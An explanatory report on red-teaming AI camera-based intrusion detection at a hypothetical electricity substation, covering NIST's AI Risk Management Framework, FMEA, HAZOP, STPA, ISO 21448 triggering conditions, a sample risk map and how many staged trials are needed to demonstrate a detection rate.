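# Red-teaming AI systems against a risk map, with weather and other operating conditions in camera-based security detection

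## What it means to red-team a system against a risk map

Red-teaming means testing a plan, an organisation or a machine by trying to make it fail. A red-team exercise is an organised test of this kind, carried out for the people responsible for the system. Some red teams choose their targets by experience and instinct, while others work from a risk map, which is a written list of the ways a system may fail where it is used, with causes, consequences and priorities. Each entry describes a failure mode, which is one way the system stops doing what it should. The team turns the entry into something it can measure and then tries to cause the failure.

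For example, an imaginary electricity substation has 20 fixed visible-light cameras, each covering 100 metres of fence, for a total of two kilometres. When software detects a person at the fence in the video, it sends an alarm to a guard in a control room many kilometres away. One high-priority entry on the site's risk map might be that in fog, camera 14 produces no alarm for a person at the far end of its stretch, so an intruder reaches the transformers without the guard knowing.

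### From war games to AI

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red teaming" to the Prussian army of the early 19th century, whose officers played a tabletop war game called *Kriegsspiel* with blue pieces for their own forces and red ones for the enemy. (The paper's history relies on secondary sources, so the details deserve some caution.) During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Department of Defense set up formal red teams, and an army school at Fort Leavenworth began teaching officers to challenge assumptions that everyone around them shared.

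Red-teaming entered computer security in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency had independent evaluators play the attacker against classified systems. Later exercises also included physical break-ins and deceiving staff. The term was little known in AI until ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what was then the largest AI red-teaming exercise. Majumdar and colleagues' working definition of AI red-teaming is structured testing to find flaws and vulnerabilities in AI systems, usually in a controlled environment and with the developer's cooperation. They add that specialists still disagree about its scope and how to judge the results.

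Their main complaint is that AI red teams have come to concentrate on the model, especially the language model, and neglect the system around it. They also object to treating red-teaming as a hunt for clever ways to break things. They think a red team should ask what the builders did or failed to do that could lead to failure in real use. By that standard, fog and an inattentive guard are as legitimate subjects for a red team as a burglar.

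### How it differs from a benchmark and an acceptance test

A benchmark scores every system on the same test material in the same way, so that systems can be compared. If two detectors process the same 10,000 images and one finds more of the people in them, a buyer has a reason to prefer it. But the score is an average over somebody else's images, few of which may look like the fence at the substation. *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), describes a recent official move away from such one-size-fits-all tests. In August 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, published a draft framework that gives organisations a four-stage method for building an assessment from their own test objectives.

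An acceptance test checks whether a supplier has delivered what the contract requires, and the result is a pass or a fail. At the substation, the installer's staff might cross the fence line in front of each camera on a dry afternoon, see 20 alarms arrive, and hand over the system. A red team would come on a wet night, pick the stretch with the poorest lighting, and send someone along it at a crawl. If the alarm still came, the team would try something harder. It would then report a list of failures and the circumstances that produced them.

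The boundary between red-teaming and acceptance testing is not sharp. Majumdar and colleagues liken red-teaming to acceptance testing in software, and they warn that testing before deployment cannot anticipate every problem. A risk map makes the two more alike because it gives the red team fixed questions to answer. They still differ in intent, since an acceptance test succeeds when the system passes, while a red-team exercise is useful when it finds a failure that the owner can still correct.

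### The NIST framework: the map comes before the measurement

NIST set out the principle that a map should come before measurement in its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework*, releasing version 1.0 on 26 January 2023. The framework's central chapter, *AI RMF Core* (2023), divides the work of managing AI risk into four functions.

- **Govern:** the organisation settles who answers for the system's risks, how much risk it will tolerate and which procedures apply. This function runs through the other three.
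- **Map:** it establishes what the system is for, where it will operate and what could go wrong there.
- **Measure:** it tests and monitors the system, by numbers or by qualitative judgement.
- **Manage:** it decides what to do about each risk, which can mean reducing, transferring, avoiding or accepting it. For the substation, that might be a foot patrol on foggy nights.

For a red team, the link that matters is between Map and Measure. "Outcomes in the map function are the basis for the measure and manage functions," NIST writes, and a provision under Measure has the organisation choose metrics for the risks it has mapped, starting with the most significant. A risk missing from the map will therefore go untested. If nobody at the substation thought of low sun, nobody will run a trial at sunrise. The results will contain no figure for low sun, and a reader won't be able to tell whether it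 was left out because it is harmless or because nobody considered it.

NIST's text offers some protection against this, since it says that the functions form no strict sequence, that the process should be iterative, and that organisations should keep looking for risks they did not anticipate. A red team can help by looking for entries missing from the map as well as testing those already on it. This search is closer to the old military purpose of disputing shared assumptions than testing from a list is.

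NIST reports in a notice above its *Executive Summary* (2023) that it is revising the framework, and that the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed it to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Those deletions don't affect the link between Map and Measure, though the revision may go further than the instruction.

NIST also plans a version of its framework for places like the substation. A "profile" adapts the general framework to one field, and on 7 April 2026 Sheh and Stanley (2026), in *Concept Note*, announced a profile for trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) lists energy, water and transportation among the sectors covered. In the note, NIST states its aims and asks operators for their experience, but gives no requirements or test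 methods. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page last changed on 30 September 2026, still listed the profile as a concept note, and no draft had appeared by early December. (The page's title follows the Trump administration's new term for AI, as MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* explains.) For now, a substation operator who wants to follow NIST has to adapt version 1.0 without sector guidance from the profile.

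### Opponents and surroundings

An intruder can deliberately make the system fail by shining a torch into the lens, cutting a cable, approaching behind a sheet of cardboard, or wearing a printed pattern that lowers the detector's score for a person. Failures can also come from the surroundings, such as fog, glare, a spider's web across the housing, or a burned-out lamp. Engineers use the term "operating condition" for a state of the surroundings or equipment that affects performance, whether or not anyone intended it.

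Attacks and operating conditions have separate literatures. In November, NIST (2026) issued a draft vocabulary of attacks on machine learning, which classifies them by features such as the stage of the system's life at which they occur and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It focuses on AI agents, so it offers a camera operator little beyond the habit of asking about these features. A taxonomy of this kind doesn't cover conditions such as fog, which involve no attacker.

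A security system should be tested against attacks and operating conditions in the same exercise, chiefly because an intruder can choose the weather. Suppose that a substation has fog for 2% of the year, and that its cameras detect 95% of intrusions in clear air and 50% in fog. If intrusions are spread evenly over the year, the combined detection rate is 0.98 × 95% + 0.02 × 50%, or about 94%, so fog barely changes the average. But for an intruder who waits for fog, the rate is 50%. He gets the benefit of an attack on the system without touching it. A dark picture also leaves the fence unprotected whether a lamp failed or somebody broke it, and the guard can't always tell which happened.

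NIST's recent work also considers attacks together with other causes of failure. Sheh and Stanley's examples of trustworthy AI in infrastructure include a facility-monitoring system that is protected against hostile input and whose operators watch for changes in the environment that take it outside the conditions it was verified for. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) counts both attacks on AI systems and harm from malfunction as incidents to prepare for.

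Weather hazards and deliberate attacks merit separate entries on the risk map. They call for different expertise and often different remedies, and MeriTalk reports that NIST may split its incident-response guidance into one part for cybersecurity incidents and another for misuse and malfunction. Their likelihoods also rest on different evidence. Weather records show how often fog occurs at a site, but no record shows how often a determined intruder will exploit it. However, if two teams handled these risks without ever meeting, neither would be responsible for an intruder who plans for a foggy night.

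### The camera detection chain

The detector, which is what people usually mean by "the AI", is only one of eight links in the chain between a person at the fence and a guard who responds.

*Light* comes first. A visible-light camera records sunlight or lamplight reflected by the scene. If a person and the background reflect nearly the same amount, later stages have little contrast to detect.

The *lens* forms the image and determines how large a person appears in it. Suppose each substation camera stands at one end of its stretch and points along the fence, with a 1,920-pixel-wide picture and a 30-degree field of view. A person's height in pixels is then roughly *f* × *H* / *d*, where *H* is the person's height in metres, *d* the distance in metres, and *f* the focal length in pixels, here 960 / tan 15°, or about 3,580. Someone 1.7 metres tall fills about 305 pixels at 20 metres and about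 61 at 100 metres. Coverage is therefore weakest at the far end of each stretch, even in clear weather. Dirt or water on the glass in front of the lens affects every picture until somebody cleans it off.

The *sensor* converts light into numbers over a short exposure. Too much light pushes the values to their maximum and erases detail, while random noise hides the person when there is too little. A longer exposure gathers more light but blurs movement. At an exposure of one twenty-fifth of a second, a person running across the view at five metres a second is blurred across 20 centimetres, a large fraction of a body's width.

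*Compression* shrinks the video so that the network can carry it. The encoder discards fine detail and stores much of each frame as changes from the previous one. When the data rate is capped, a scene with a lot of movement leaves less data for each part of the picture, including the distant person. Some cameras run the detector on board, before compression. At the substation, the detector runs on a server, so it receives compressed video.

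The *detector* is a program, today usually a neural network, that has learned from example images to mark regions of a picture and label them "person" or "vehicle". It gives each label a confidence score, for example between 0 and 1. A score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean that the label has a 90% chance of being right, particularly in pictures unlike the ones the detector learned from.

The *confidence threshold* turns the score into a yes or a no. If a crawling person scores 0.42 and a wind-blown plastic sack scores 0.55, a threshold of 0.5 counts the sack as a detection but not the person. At 0.4 both count, and at 0.6 neither does. No threshold separates the two correctly because the error occurs at an earlier stage, so an installer who adjusts the threshold can only choose whether to accept a false alarm, a missed person, or both.

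The *alarm* rule decides which detections reach the guard. It may require that a person be detected in several successive frames, or inside a zone drawn along the fence. Such rules suppress momentary errors, but they add some delay and miss people who appear only for brief moments. Because of these rules, a detector's success rate on single frames does not measure the system's success rate on whole intrusions.

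The *human operator* comes last, a remote guard who opens a short clip and decides whether to act. The clip has passed through the same lens, sensor and compression as the detector's input, so conditions that make the software fail may well leave the guard uncertain too.

### Misses, nuisance alarms and false alarms

A *miss* is a real event, such as an intrusion, for which the system raises no alarm in the time allowed. An alarm that arrives after the intruder has moved past the fence can therefore count as a miss. *Detection probability* is the share of real events for which the system raises an alarm in time. If testers stage 50 intrusions and 46 produce an alarm in time, there are four misses and the estimated detection probability is 92%.

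An unwanted alarm is a *nuisance alarm* if it has an identifiable harmless cause, such as rain, an animal or a shadow, and a *false alarm* if nobody can find a cause. Many people in the trade call both "false alarms", which hides a practical difference. An owner can cut back a branch or move a lamp to prevent nuisance alarms, but has no such starting point when the cause is unknown. The classification also depends on how hard people look for a cause, since a nuisance alarm that nobody investigates will look like a false alarm.

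Detection probability covers only the steps up to the alarm. If the substation's system raises an alarm for 95% of intrusions and the guard acts correctly on 90% of those alarms, a response follows in about 86% of cases. The guard's 90% depends heavily on the number of unwanted alarms. Five nuisance alarms per camera per day across 20 cameras add up to 100 a day, or roughly one every 14 minutes. Majumdar and colleagues note that automated monitoring often generates so many mistaken alerts that the people who receive them tire and may miss real incidents. A guard who has muted camera 14 because a flapping sack kept triggering it will not respond to an intruder there, even if the system raises every alarm it should.

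## Building the list of anticipated failures

People building a risk map start with what they already know about the site: drawings, camera positions, supplier manuals, weather records, the maintenance log, and the memories of guards and technicians. From this they produce a table with a row for each failure mode. This is difficult because people who try to list everything that could go wrong tend to list what went wrong last time. Safety engineers have developed several methods to help them anticipate other failures.

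### What the Map function asks for

NIST divides its Map function into numbered subcategories, and a handful of them supply most of the entries for a camera system.

Under Map 1.1, the organisation documents what the system is for, where it will operate, who will use it, what those users expect, and what assumptions it has made about these. The team can turn each assumption into an entry on the list by supposing that it is wrong. For example, if the substation's designer assumed that intruders walk upright and that every lamp works, the failure modes are missing a person who crawls and missing a person under a dead lamp.

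Map 2.2 covers the limits of the system's knowledge and how people will use and oversee its output. NIST suggests actions for each subcategory in an online Playbook, and *Framing the Risk Management Framework* (Fergusson, 2023), written for the US privacy organisation EPIC, sorts them into plainer instructions. Those for 2.2 include documenting the conditions that lie outside the system's intended use. For example, a camera's data sheet may state a minimum light level, and any hours when the fence is darker than that belong on the risk map. The oversight part of 2.2 raises questions about the guard, such as how many alarms he can handle in an hour and what he does when a clip shows only grey.

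Map 3.2 covers the costs of errors, including those that aren't financial. The Playbook breaks this down into who or what could be harmed, when and how. At the substation, a miss might end in stolen copper, a blackout, or the electrocution of the intruder, while an unwanted alarm takes up a few minutes of attention and sometimes leads to a wasted drive. Rain can cause both, but the consequences differ so much that the two errors need separate rows.

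Map 4 extends the search to components from other companies. The substation's owner probably bought the cameras, their built-in software, the trained detector and the recording system from several suppliers. The Playbook recommends inventorying all such material and checking suppliers' plans for updates. An update that strengthens a camera's noise reduction could smear a slow-moving figure at night, even if nobody at the substation had changed anything.

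Finally, Map 5.1 calls for the likelihood and magnitude of each impact. NIST lists evidence such as past uses in similar settings, feedback from outsiders, and public incident reports, so the list can also include failures seen at other sites. A weather station can supply the hours of fog per year, but the chance that an intruder will crawl is a guess, and the map should show which ratings are guesses.

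Under Measure 1.1, which covers choosing metrics, organisations also document the risks they will not or cannot measure. Low sun at the substation would be one such risk if every morning of the trial was cloudy.

The methods below are meant to help a team identify failures that no one has thought of yet, which none of the above does.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) goes through a system part by part. The US military issued a procedure for it in 1949, and manufacturers in many industries now use some version of these steps:

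1. List the parts of the system and what each one should do.
2. For each part, list the ways in which it could stop doing so.
3. Trace the effect of each failure on the whole system, look for its causes, and note the safeguards that already exist.
4. Rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity (how bad the effect is), occurrence (how often the cause arises) and detectability.
5. Multiply the three ratings to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000, deal with the highest numbers first, and rate again after each remedy.

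In FMEA, detectability refers to whether anyone would notice a fault before it did harm, and a high rating means they probably wouldn't. The word is confusing when the system is itself a detector, because readers could take it to mean the share of intruders who set off an alarm.

Multiplying the ratings can produce odd priorities. Suppose the substation's team rates a missed intruder in fog at 9 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 5 for detectability, and rates nuisance alarms from spiders' webs at 3, 6 and 5. The products are 9 × 2 × 5 = 90 and 3 × 6 × 5 = 90, so both failures get the same priority even though missing an intruder is much more serious.

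Multiplying the ratings is a problem because they are only ranks. A severity of 6 counts twice as much as a severity of 3 in the product, though nobody has established that it is twice as bad. A one-point change also affects the product most when it is made to the lowest rating. If the team raises the fog entry's occurrence from 2 to 3, the product rises from 90 to 135, whereas raising the severity from 9 to 10 brings it only to 100. The team often knows least about occurrence. In 2019, a joint handbook from the American and German car industries replaced the product with a table that gives severity the most weight. A red team can do much the same by sorting its entries by severity and using the other ratings to break ties.

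In security work, an intruder can wait for a rare condition. The team should therefore record how often each condition occurs and, separately, whether an intruder could choose to act when it does.

A deeper limitation of FMEA for cameras is that it starts from parts that fail. The system can miss a person in fog even when the camera, network and detector are all working as designed.

### Guide words and computer vision

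A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) begins with deviations from what the designers intended, whether or not a part has failed. The British company ICI developed it for chemical plants. A team from several disciplines combines an item, one of its parameters and a short guide word, and asks what the combination could mean. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) gives the example of a valve (the item), its flow (the parameter) and "too much" (the guide word). The team then looks for causes, consequences and remedies. Many combinations are meaningless, but working through all of them makes the team consider events it would not have thought of unprompted.

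The same paper notes that the standard guide words don't fit automated vehicles. Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues had already adapted them for computer vision in *CV-HAZOP* (2015). They chose HAZOP over FMEA partly because it suits systems that analysts know little about at the start. Their model divides the path of information from the scene to the software into seven locations: light sources, the medium the light crosses, single objects, interactions between objects, the camera's optics and mechanics, its electronics, and the algorithm. They assign each hazard to the location where it first arises. They also added five guide words about space and five about time to the seven standard ones, which include "no", "more", "less" and "as well as".

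Several guide words directly produce entries for the substation. "Less", applied to the transparency of the air, gives fog. "Where else", applied to the direction of the light, gives a low sun shining into the lens. "As well as", applied to the front glass, gives raindrops, and "remote", applied to a person's position, gives a figure too small to recognise at the far end of the fence.

Zendel and colleagues combined 52 parameters with 17 guide words, which gave them 884 combinations to interpret. Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger report that nine experts spent a year on the work. Because one combination can have several meanings, the work produced 947 distinct entries. *Test data for dependable computer vision applications*, a later account of the checklist, gives the number as more than 1,000.

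They then used the list to judge three public collections of test images for stereo vision, in which software estimates distance from two cameras side by side. Six experts went through the 947 entries, set aside 552 as irrelevant to the task and 106 as impossible to verify from the images, and kept 289. They found at least one example of 34 of these hazards in the Middlebury images of 2006, 57 in the Middlebury images of 2014, and 76 in KITTI, a collection of street scenes. Even KITTI covered only about 26% of the 289. All three collections lacked many effects of the medium (such as fog and rain in the air), the sensor, and several light sources acting together. A good score on these images would therefore be little evidence to the substation's owner of how well a system works on a wet night.

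A long list of hazards is useful only if the hazards make the task harder. To check this, Zendel and colleagues marked the parts of the images that contained a hazard and ran six stereo algorithms. For every combination of algorithm and collection, the error rate in the marked areas was 1.05 to 2.23 times the rate over the whole image. Randomly placed boxes of similar size had roughly the same error rate as the whole image, which suggests that the experts had identified difficult areas. The KITTI figures were erratic because fewer than half of that collection's pixels had a known correct answer. *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (Zendel et al., 2017) supports the finding with an improved checklist, five collections and nine algorithms.

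This evidence concerns stereo matching, however, which is not what the substation's detector does. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) points out that neither CV-HAZOP nor its extension to lidar (distance measurement by laser) included measurements of how the hazards affect deep-learning object detectors. Each checklist entry is therefore a suspected hazard that the red team still has to test.

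There are also too many combinations of hazards to test them all. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) warns that trying to cover the checklist systematically leads to a combinatorial explosion. The 289 stereo hazards alone form 41,616 pairs, so a red team has to choose the pairs that occur together at its own site, such as rain and darkness.

### Systems-theoretic process analysis

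The CV-HAZOP model ends at the algorithm, so it contains no guard. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is better at finding failures that involve people. It treats an accident as a breakdown of control, which can happen even when every part does its job. The analysis has four steps:

1. Decide which losses matter and which states of the system could lead to them. At the substation, one loss is damage to the transformers, and one dangerous state is a person inside the fence without the guard's knowledge.
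2. Draw the control structure: who or what gives instructions, to whom, and what information comes back. The guard can send a patrol or mute a camera, and he relies on the clips that the server sends him. His manager sets his workload and the alarm threshold.
3. For each instruction, consider four ways in which it could be dangerous. Somebody fails to give it when it is needed, gives it when it does harm, gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or lets it run for too long or stops it too soon.
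4. Work out how each of these could come about.

An instruction to mute a camera can last too long. For example, a guard might mute camera 14 and go off duty without unmuting it. The software has no timer for muting, the handover sheet has no space for it, and the next guard assumes that no alerts means no one is at the fence. An FMEA of the camera, server and network could easily overlook this sequence, since none of them failed.

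STPA takes time, and its results depend on how honestly the team draws the control structure. It gives no scores, so the team still has to set priorities. It also cannot show how thick fog must be before the system misses people.

### Triggering conditions

The car industry had to deal with cameras that work as designed but still fail to see. In June 2022, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, which covers hazards that arise without an electronic fault, for example when a function cannot perceive its surroundings correctly or cope with diverse environmental conditions. ISO calls these weaknesses functional insufficiencies and notes that they are particularly relevant to machine learning.

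An insufficiency does no harm until something exposes it, which the standard terms a triggering condition. The CCAM Taxonomy's *Triggering condition* (2024), an entry in a glossary of automated driving, defines the term as specific conditions that set off a system reaction that may lead to a hazardous event. In the glossary's example, a car's automatic emergency brake mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and stops the car on a motorway. This happens only when the detector has that weakness and the road has such a sign.

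For the substation, the triggering condition is fog, the insufficiency is that the detector cannot separate a person from a background of similar brightness, and the result is a missing alarm. Recording both the condition and the insufficiency in each row helps testers decide when to test and engineers decide what to improve. Dusk, or dark clothing against a dark wall, could expose the same weakness, so these can be added as further rows.

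*A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes how engineers turn the standard into tests. They define the operating limits, identify triggering conditions, build scenarios around them, and derive concrete test cases with pass/fail criteria. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains that engineers then modify the system or restrict its use where necessary, and that the manufacturer keeps monitoring for problems once the vehicles are on the road.

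A condition must do more than degrade the image to belong in the map. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) counts a simulated scenario as a triggering condition only if running it exposes a gap that violates a safety constraint. The paper writes the violation as *g* < 0. For the fence, *g* could be the time allowed for an alarm minus the time the alarm takes. If the system is allowed ten seconds and takes fourteen in fog of a certain density, *g* is −4 and that density qualifies. If it takes six, *g* is +4 and that density does not qualify, even if the image looks poor.

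Entries can also be too broad. *When and How Severely* (2026), a study of AI driving models, found that one overall limit on sensor noise was too strict for four of six driving scenarios, so a single entry for "sensor noise" would rule out acceptable operation. An entry for "fog" that covers the whole substation has the same problem, since a person 20 metres from the camera may still be visible in fog that hides someone at 100 metres.

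ISO 21448 also has gaps. Wan (2025), in *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance*, a master's thesis from Munich, finds no mature method for identifying triggering conditions systematically. ISO's 2021 draft of the standard contains annexes on adapting older safety analyses to the task and on applying STPA, so the other methods remain necessary. According to ISO, the final version also excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. That exclusion is reasonable for cars, because few people in traffic try to avoid being seen, but fence cameras are installed to detect people who do. The standard may change, since the British Standards Institution lists its edition as current but under review.

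### Failures with and without an attacker

A team can check whether its list is one-sided by comparing it with *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, a taxonomy that researchers at Microsoft and Harvard published in 2019. The taxonomy divides failures into intentional ones, in which somebody attacks the system to mislead it or steal from it, and unintentional ones, in which the system produces an unsafe result without an attacker. The unintentional group includes differences between the test environment and the place of use, common corruptions of the input such as noise or tilted images, and incomplete testing. If every failure on the list falls in one group, the team has probably left something out.

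The division between deliberate attacks and accidental failures works less well at a fence, where an intruder may crawl on purpose but know nothing about the detector. A risk map can handle such cases by recording the physical cause in one column and whether an intruder could choose or create it in another.

*Trustworthiness for AI in Defence (TAID)* (2025), by the European defence specialists of the TAID Working Group, keeps both groups in one list and gives the damage, metrics and mitigation for each risk. Its entries range from poisoned training data to test data that misrepresent the climate, the balance of day and night, or the sensor's position. In one entry especially relevant to cameras, rain or motion blur may make a system highly confident in wrong predictions. The metrics for this risk are reliability and reproducibility, which a red team would still have to turn into figures for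 a particular fence.

### Do these methods suit AI at all?

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer then at the security company Trail of Bits, thinks AI researchers have borrowed some of these techniques without understanding what they were for. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that hardware methods such as FMEA assume that failures are random. A component wears out or radiation disturbs it, and engineers base the analysis on the average time they measure between such failures. Software failures are systematic, meaning each has a definite cause that only a change to the design or something similar will remove. A neural network is harder still to analyze, because its designers determine how it learns but not what it learns. She adds that a method focused on component defects will miss failures that emerge from the whole system.

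She is right about failure rates. Nobody can look up the mean time between failures of a detector in fog, so a team that gives that failure an occurrence score of 2 may make a guess look like a measurement. She is also right about the whole system, as the muted camera shows.

Failures don't have to be random to belong on a list of failure modes. A systematic failure has a frequency because the condition that triggers it has one. If there is fog for 2% of the year and the system misses half of all intrusions in fog, those misses make up 1% of all intrusions, assuming intrusions are equally likely in all weather. The first number comes from a weather station and the second from a trial. Systematic failures are also easier to red-team, because the team can recreate the cause and expect to see the failure again, whereas it could wait years for a particular chip to wear out.

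In the introduction to ISO 21448, ISO acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could be interpreted as systematic faults, but it provides separate measures for them, alongside the measures for malfunctions in the older ISO 26262. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) sorts sensor problems between the two standards. A light detector losing sensitivity is a random hardware failure, a crash of the sensor's built-in software is a systematic failure, and light scattering off droplets in the air is a performance limit exposed by the surroundings. Some problems fall under both standards, such as a cracked lens that lets moisture condense inside. The substation's map needs to include all of these problems, whichever standard covers them.

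Khlaaf objects to treating FMEA scores as evidence of how a neural network will behave, but she accepts FMEA as one part of a wider framework and considers STPA or similar techniques necessary for complex interactions. She also recommends that an assessment begin with the operating limits, because a car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in a storm.

A recent attempt to rate such risks illustrates how much depends on judgement. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, examined five weaknesses of the networks that interpret camera images in self-driving cars:

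- poor generalisation, or unreliable performance on scenes unlike the training images;
- inefficiency, which can delay the output;
- lack of explainability, which hides the reasons for an error;
- implausible output, such as a pedestrian floating in the air;
- lack of robustness to small or malicious changes in the image.

Each weakness received two ratings, one for safety and one for security. The safety rating depended on the severity of the harm, how often the car would be exposed to the situation, and whether the driver could still prevent an accident. The security rating depended on an attack's impact and feasibility. Poor generalisation and lack of robustness received high security risk ratings. Implausible output had a low safety risk but a higher security risk, because somebody could deliberately place a misleading object in front of the car.

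Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge that they set the risk levels by their own judgement, without incident data or a wider panel of experts, so the exact ratings deserve little weight. Their method is more useful. They put each weakness through both analyses and found that poor generalisation links the two, because a scene the network has never learned can arise by chance or be arranged by an attacker. Even inefficiency could cause a failure at the substation, because a server that falls behind on a windy night may deliver its alarm after the intruder has left the fence.

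### A risk map for the substation

The map below has six rows to show the format, but a real one would have many more. For the low-sun row, suppose the fence forms a square with five cameras on each side, all looking clockwise along it. Five cameras then face east and five face west.

Each failure could let an intruder reach the transformers without a response, so the rows cannot be ranked by severity. Their priority depends instead on how much of the fence is exposed and for how long, whether an intruder could choose or predict the gap, and whether anybody would notice it first. Crawling ranks high because it may work at any camera on any night. Low sun ranks lower because it affects a few cameras for a short time, although an intruder with an almanac could predict it. The moved camera ranks between them. A knock that turns it by only two degrees shifts its aim by about 3.5 metres at a distance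 of 100 metres, which could push a narrow alarm zone off the fence, and the gap remains until somebody finds it.

These priorities are starting judgements, and the team should revise them when it has results.

| Condition | Failure mode | Cause, and the link in the chain where it begins | How often, and on what evidence | Could an intruder choose or create it? | Would anyone notice first? | Priority |
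|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | No alarm for a person at the far end of a camera's stretch | Droplets in the air reduce contrast (light) | About 2% of the year; weather records | Yes, by waiting | Yes, the guard can see it on screen | High |
| Rain on the lens | No alarm for a person behind the drops | Water on the front glass distorts part of the picture (lens) | After wind-driven rain; maintenance log and stored video | Yes, by waiting, or with a water bottle | Perhaps, if the guard looks at live video | Medium |
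| Low sun | No alarm for a person inside the glare | Direct sunlight drives pixel values to their maximum (sensor) | Five cameras at sunrise and five at sunset, for some weeks around each equinox; calculation of the sun's position | Yes, from an almanac | Unlikely, because it passes quickly | Lower |
| Crawling intruder | The person's score stays below the threshold | The detector learned mostly from upright people (detector); the supplier has yet to confirm this | Unknown; a guess | Yes, at any time | No | High |
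| Moved camera | A person crosses outside the picture or the alarm zone | Wind, a knock or a hand turns the camera (lens), so the zone no longer matches the fence (alarm) | Rarely, but it lasts until repair; maintenance log | Yes, by pushing the camera | Only if somebody compares the view with a reference picture | Medium |
| Overloaded guard | The guard dismisses a real alarm or never opens it | Around 100 nuisance alarms a day, or a camera left on mute (human operator) | Worst on windy nights; alarm log | Yes, by setting off alarms on purpose | Only if a manager reviews response times and muted cameras | High |

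## Turning a mapped risk into a measurement target

The substation's risk map lists fog as a high priority, but the entry for fog describes only a missing alarm at the far end of the stretch a camera covers. To test this, the team needs to know how thick the fog should be, how many intrusions to stage, and how many misses are too many. A measurement target settles these points by specifying a metric, a condition, a pass mark and a level of confidence. The team fixes all four before the test so that nobody can adjust them to suit the result.

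### What to measure and what to leave out

Measure 1.1, NIST's provision on choosing metrics, starts with the most significant risks on the map. At the substation those are fog, the crawling intruder and the overloaded guard. NIST's *Measure*, the Playbook chapter on this function, suggests that organisations record acceptable performance limits and what they will do if the system falls outside them. It also suggests that they record which metrics they considered but did not use, and why they left any mapped risk unmeasured.

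Rejected metrics are worth recording because a supplier may quote one later. For example, the team might reject the share of video frames in which the detector marks a person, which is easy to measure from recordings but a poor guide to whether the detector catches an intrusion.

How a team should respond to an unmeasured risk depends on why it was not measured. If the substation's trials take place in December, the team cannot test low sun, because the sun will not rise or set in line with the fence until nearer the equinox. The team might record a plan to run a trial in March and have a guard watch the affected cameras at sunrise and sunset once the glare returns. The team could have a volunteer play an intruder among live transformers, but it will not, because the volunteer might die. Waiting won't fill that gap, so the team needs other evidence, such as a trial at a disused site.

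### From harm to pass mark

For the fog entry, the harm is that an intruder reaches the transformers and nobody responds. The owner has to decide how often that may happen. Under Map 1.5, NIST has organisations determine and document their risk tolerance, but leaves the figure to them. Suppose the owner expects one attempted intrusion a year and will accept one without a response every five years. Then at least 80% of attempts must get a response.

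Since the guard acts correctly on only 90% of alarms, the probability of a response is 0.9 × *p*, where *p* is the probability of detection. For the response probability to reach 0.8, *p* must be at least 0.89, which the owner rounds up to a pass mark of 0.90. If the owner had ignored the guard's errors and set the pass mark at 0.80, a system that just met it would have led to a response in only 72% of attempts.

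The metric is the share of staged intrusions for which an alarm reaches the guard's screen within ten seconds of the person touching the fence. For the condition, the team chooses the last 20 metres of camera 14's stretch, at night, with the lamps lit and a visibility of 150 to 200 metres measured at the fence. In thicker fog the owner will send a foot patrol instead of relying on the cameras, so 150 metres becomes one of the system's operating limits. The team should set a separate target for whether the patrol sets out when visibility drops below that limit.

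The confidence level is 95%, so a system whose true detection probability is below 0.90 should have no more than a 5% chance of passing. The owner could choose a stricter level, but that would require more trials.

The 80% requirement applies to fog alone, and the owner does not average it over the year, because an intruder can wait for fog.

### How many trials?

If staged intrusions are independent and the system detects each with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* produce an alarm is *p*ⁿ. For a system with *p* = 0.90, that chance is 0.9²⁸ = 0.052 for 28 intrusions and 0.9²⁹ = 0.047 for 29, and it is smaller for a worse system. So it takes at least 29 trials to show, at 95% confidence, that the detection probability is at least 0.90, and 29 are enough only if the system misses none.

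For any other pass mark *p*, the team needs ln 0.05 / ln *p* trials, rounded up. If the plan allows one miss in *n* trials, the chance of passing is *p*ⁿ + *n*(1 − *p*)*p*ⁿ⁻¹, since the miss could fall on any of the *n* trials. For a pass mark of 0.90, this chance first drops below 0.05 at 46 trials.

| Pass mark for detection probability | Trials needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
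|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 0.95 | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 0.99 | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Demonstrating a high detection rate takes more trials than many people expect. Testers who get 46 alarms from 50 staged intrusions have shown, at 95% confidence, only that the detection probability is at least about 83%. Demonstrating at least 99% detection in fog at the same confidence takes 299 trials in fog without a miss, which few sites could stage.

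The confidence level describes how often the test would wrongly pass a poor system. It is not the probability that this particular system is good enough, because that also depends on how good such systems usually are.

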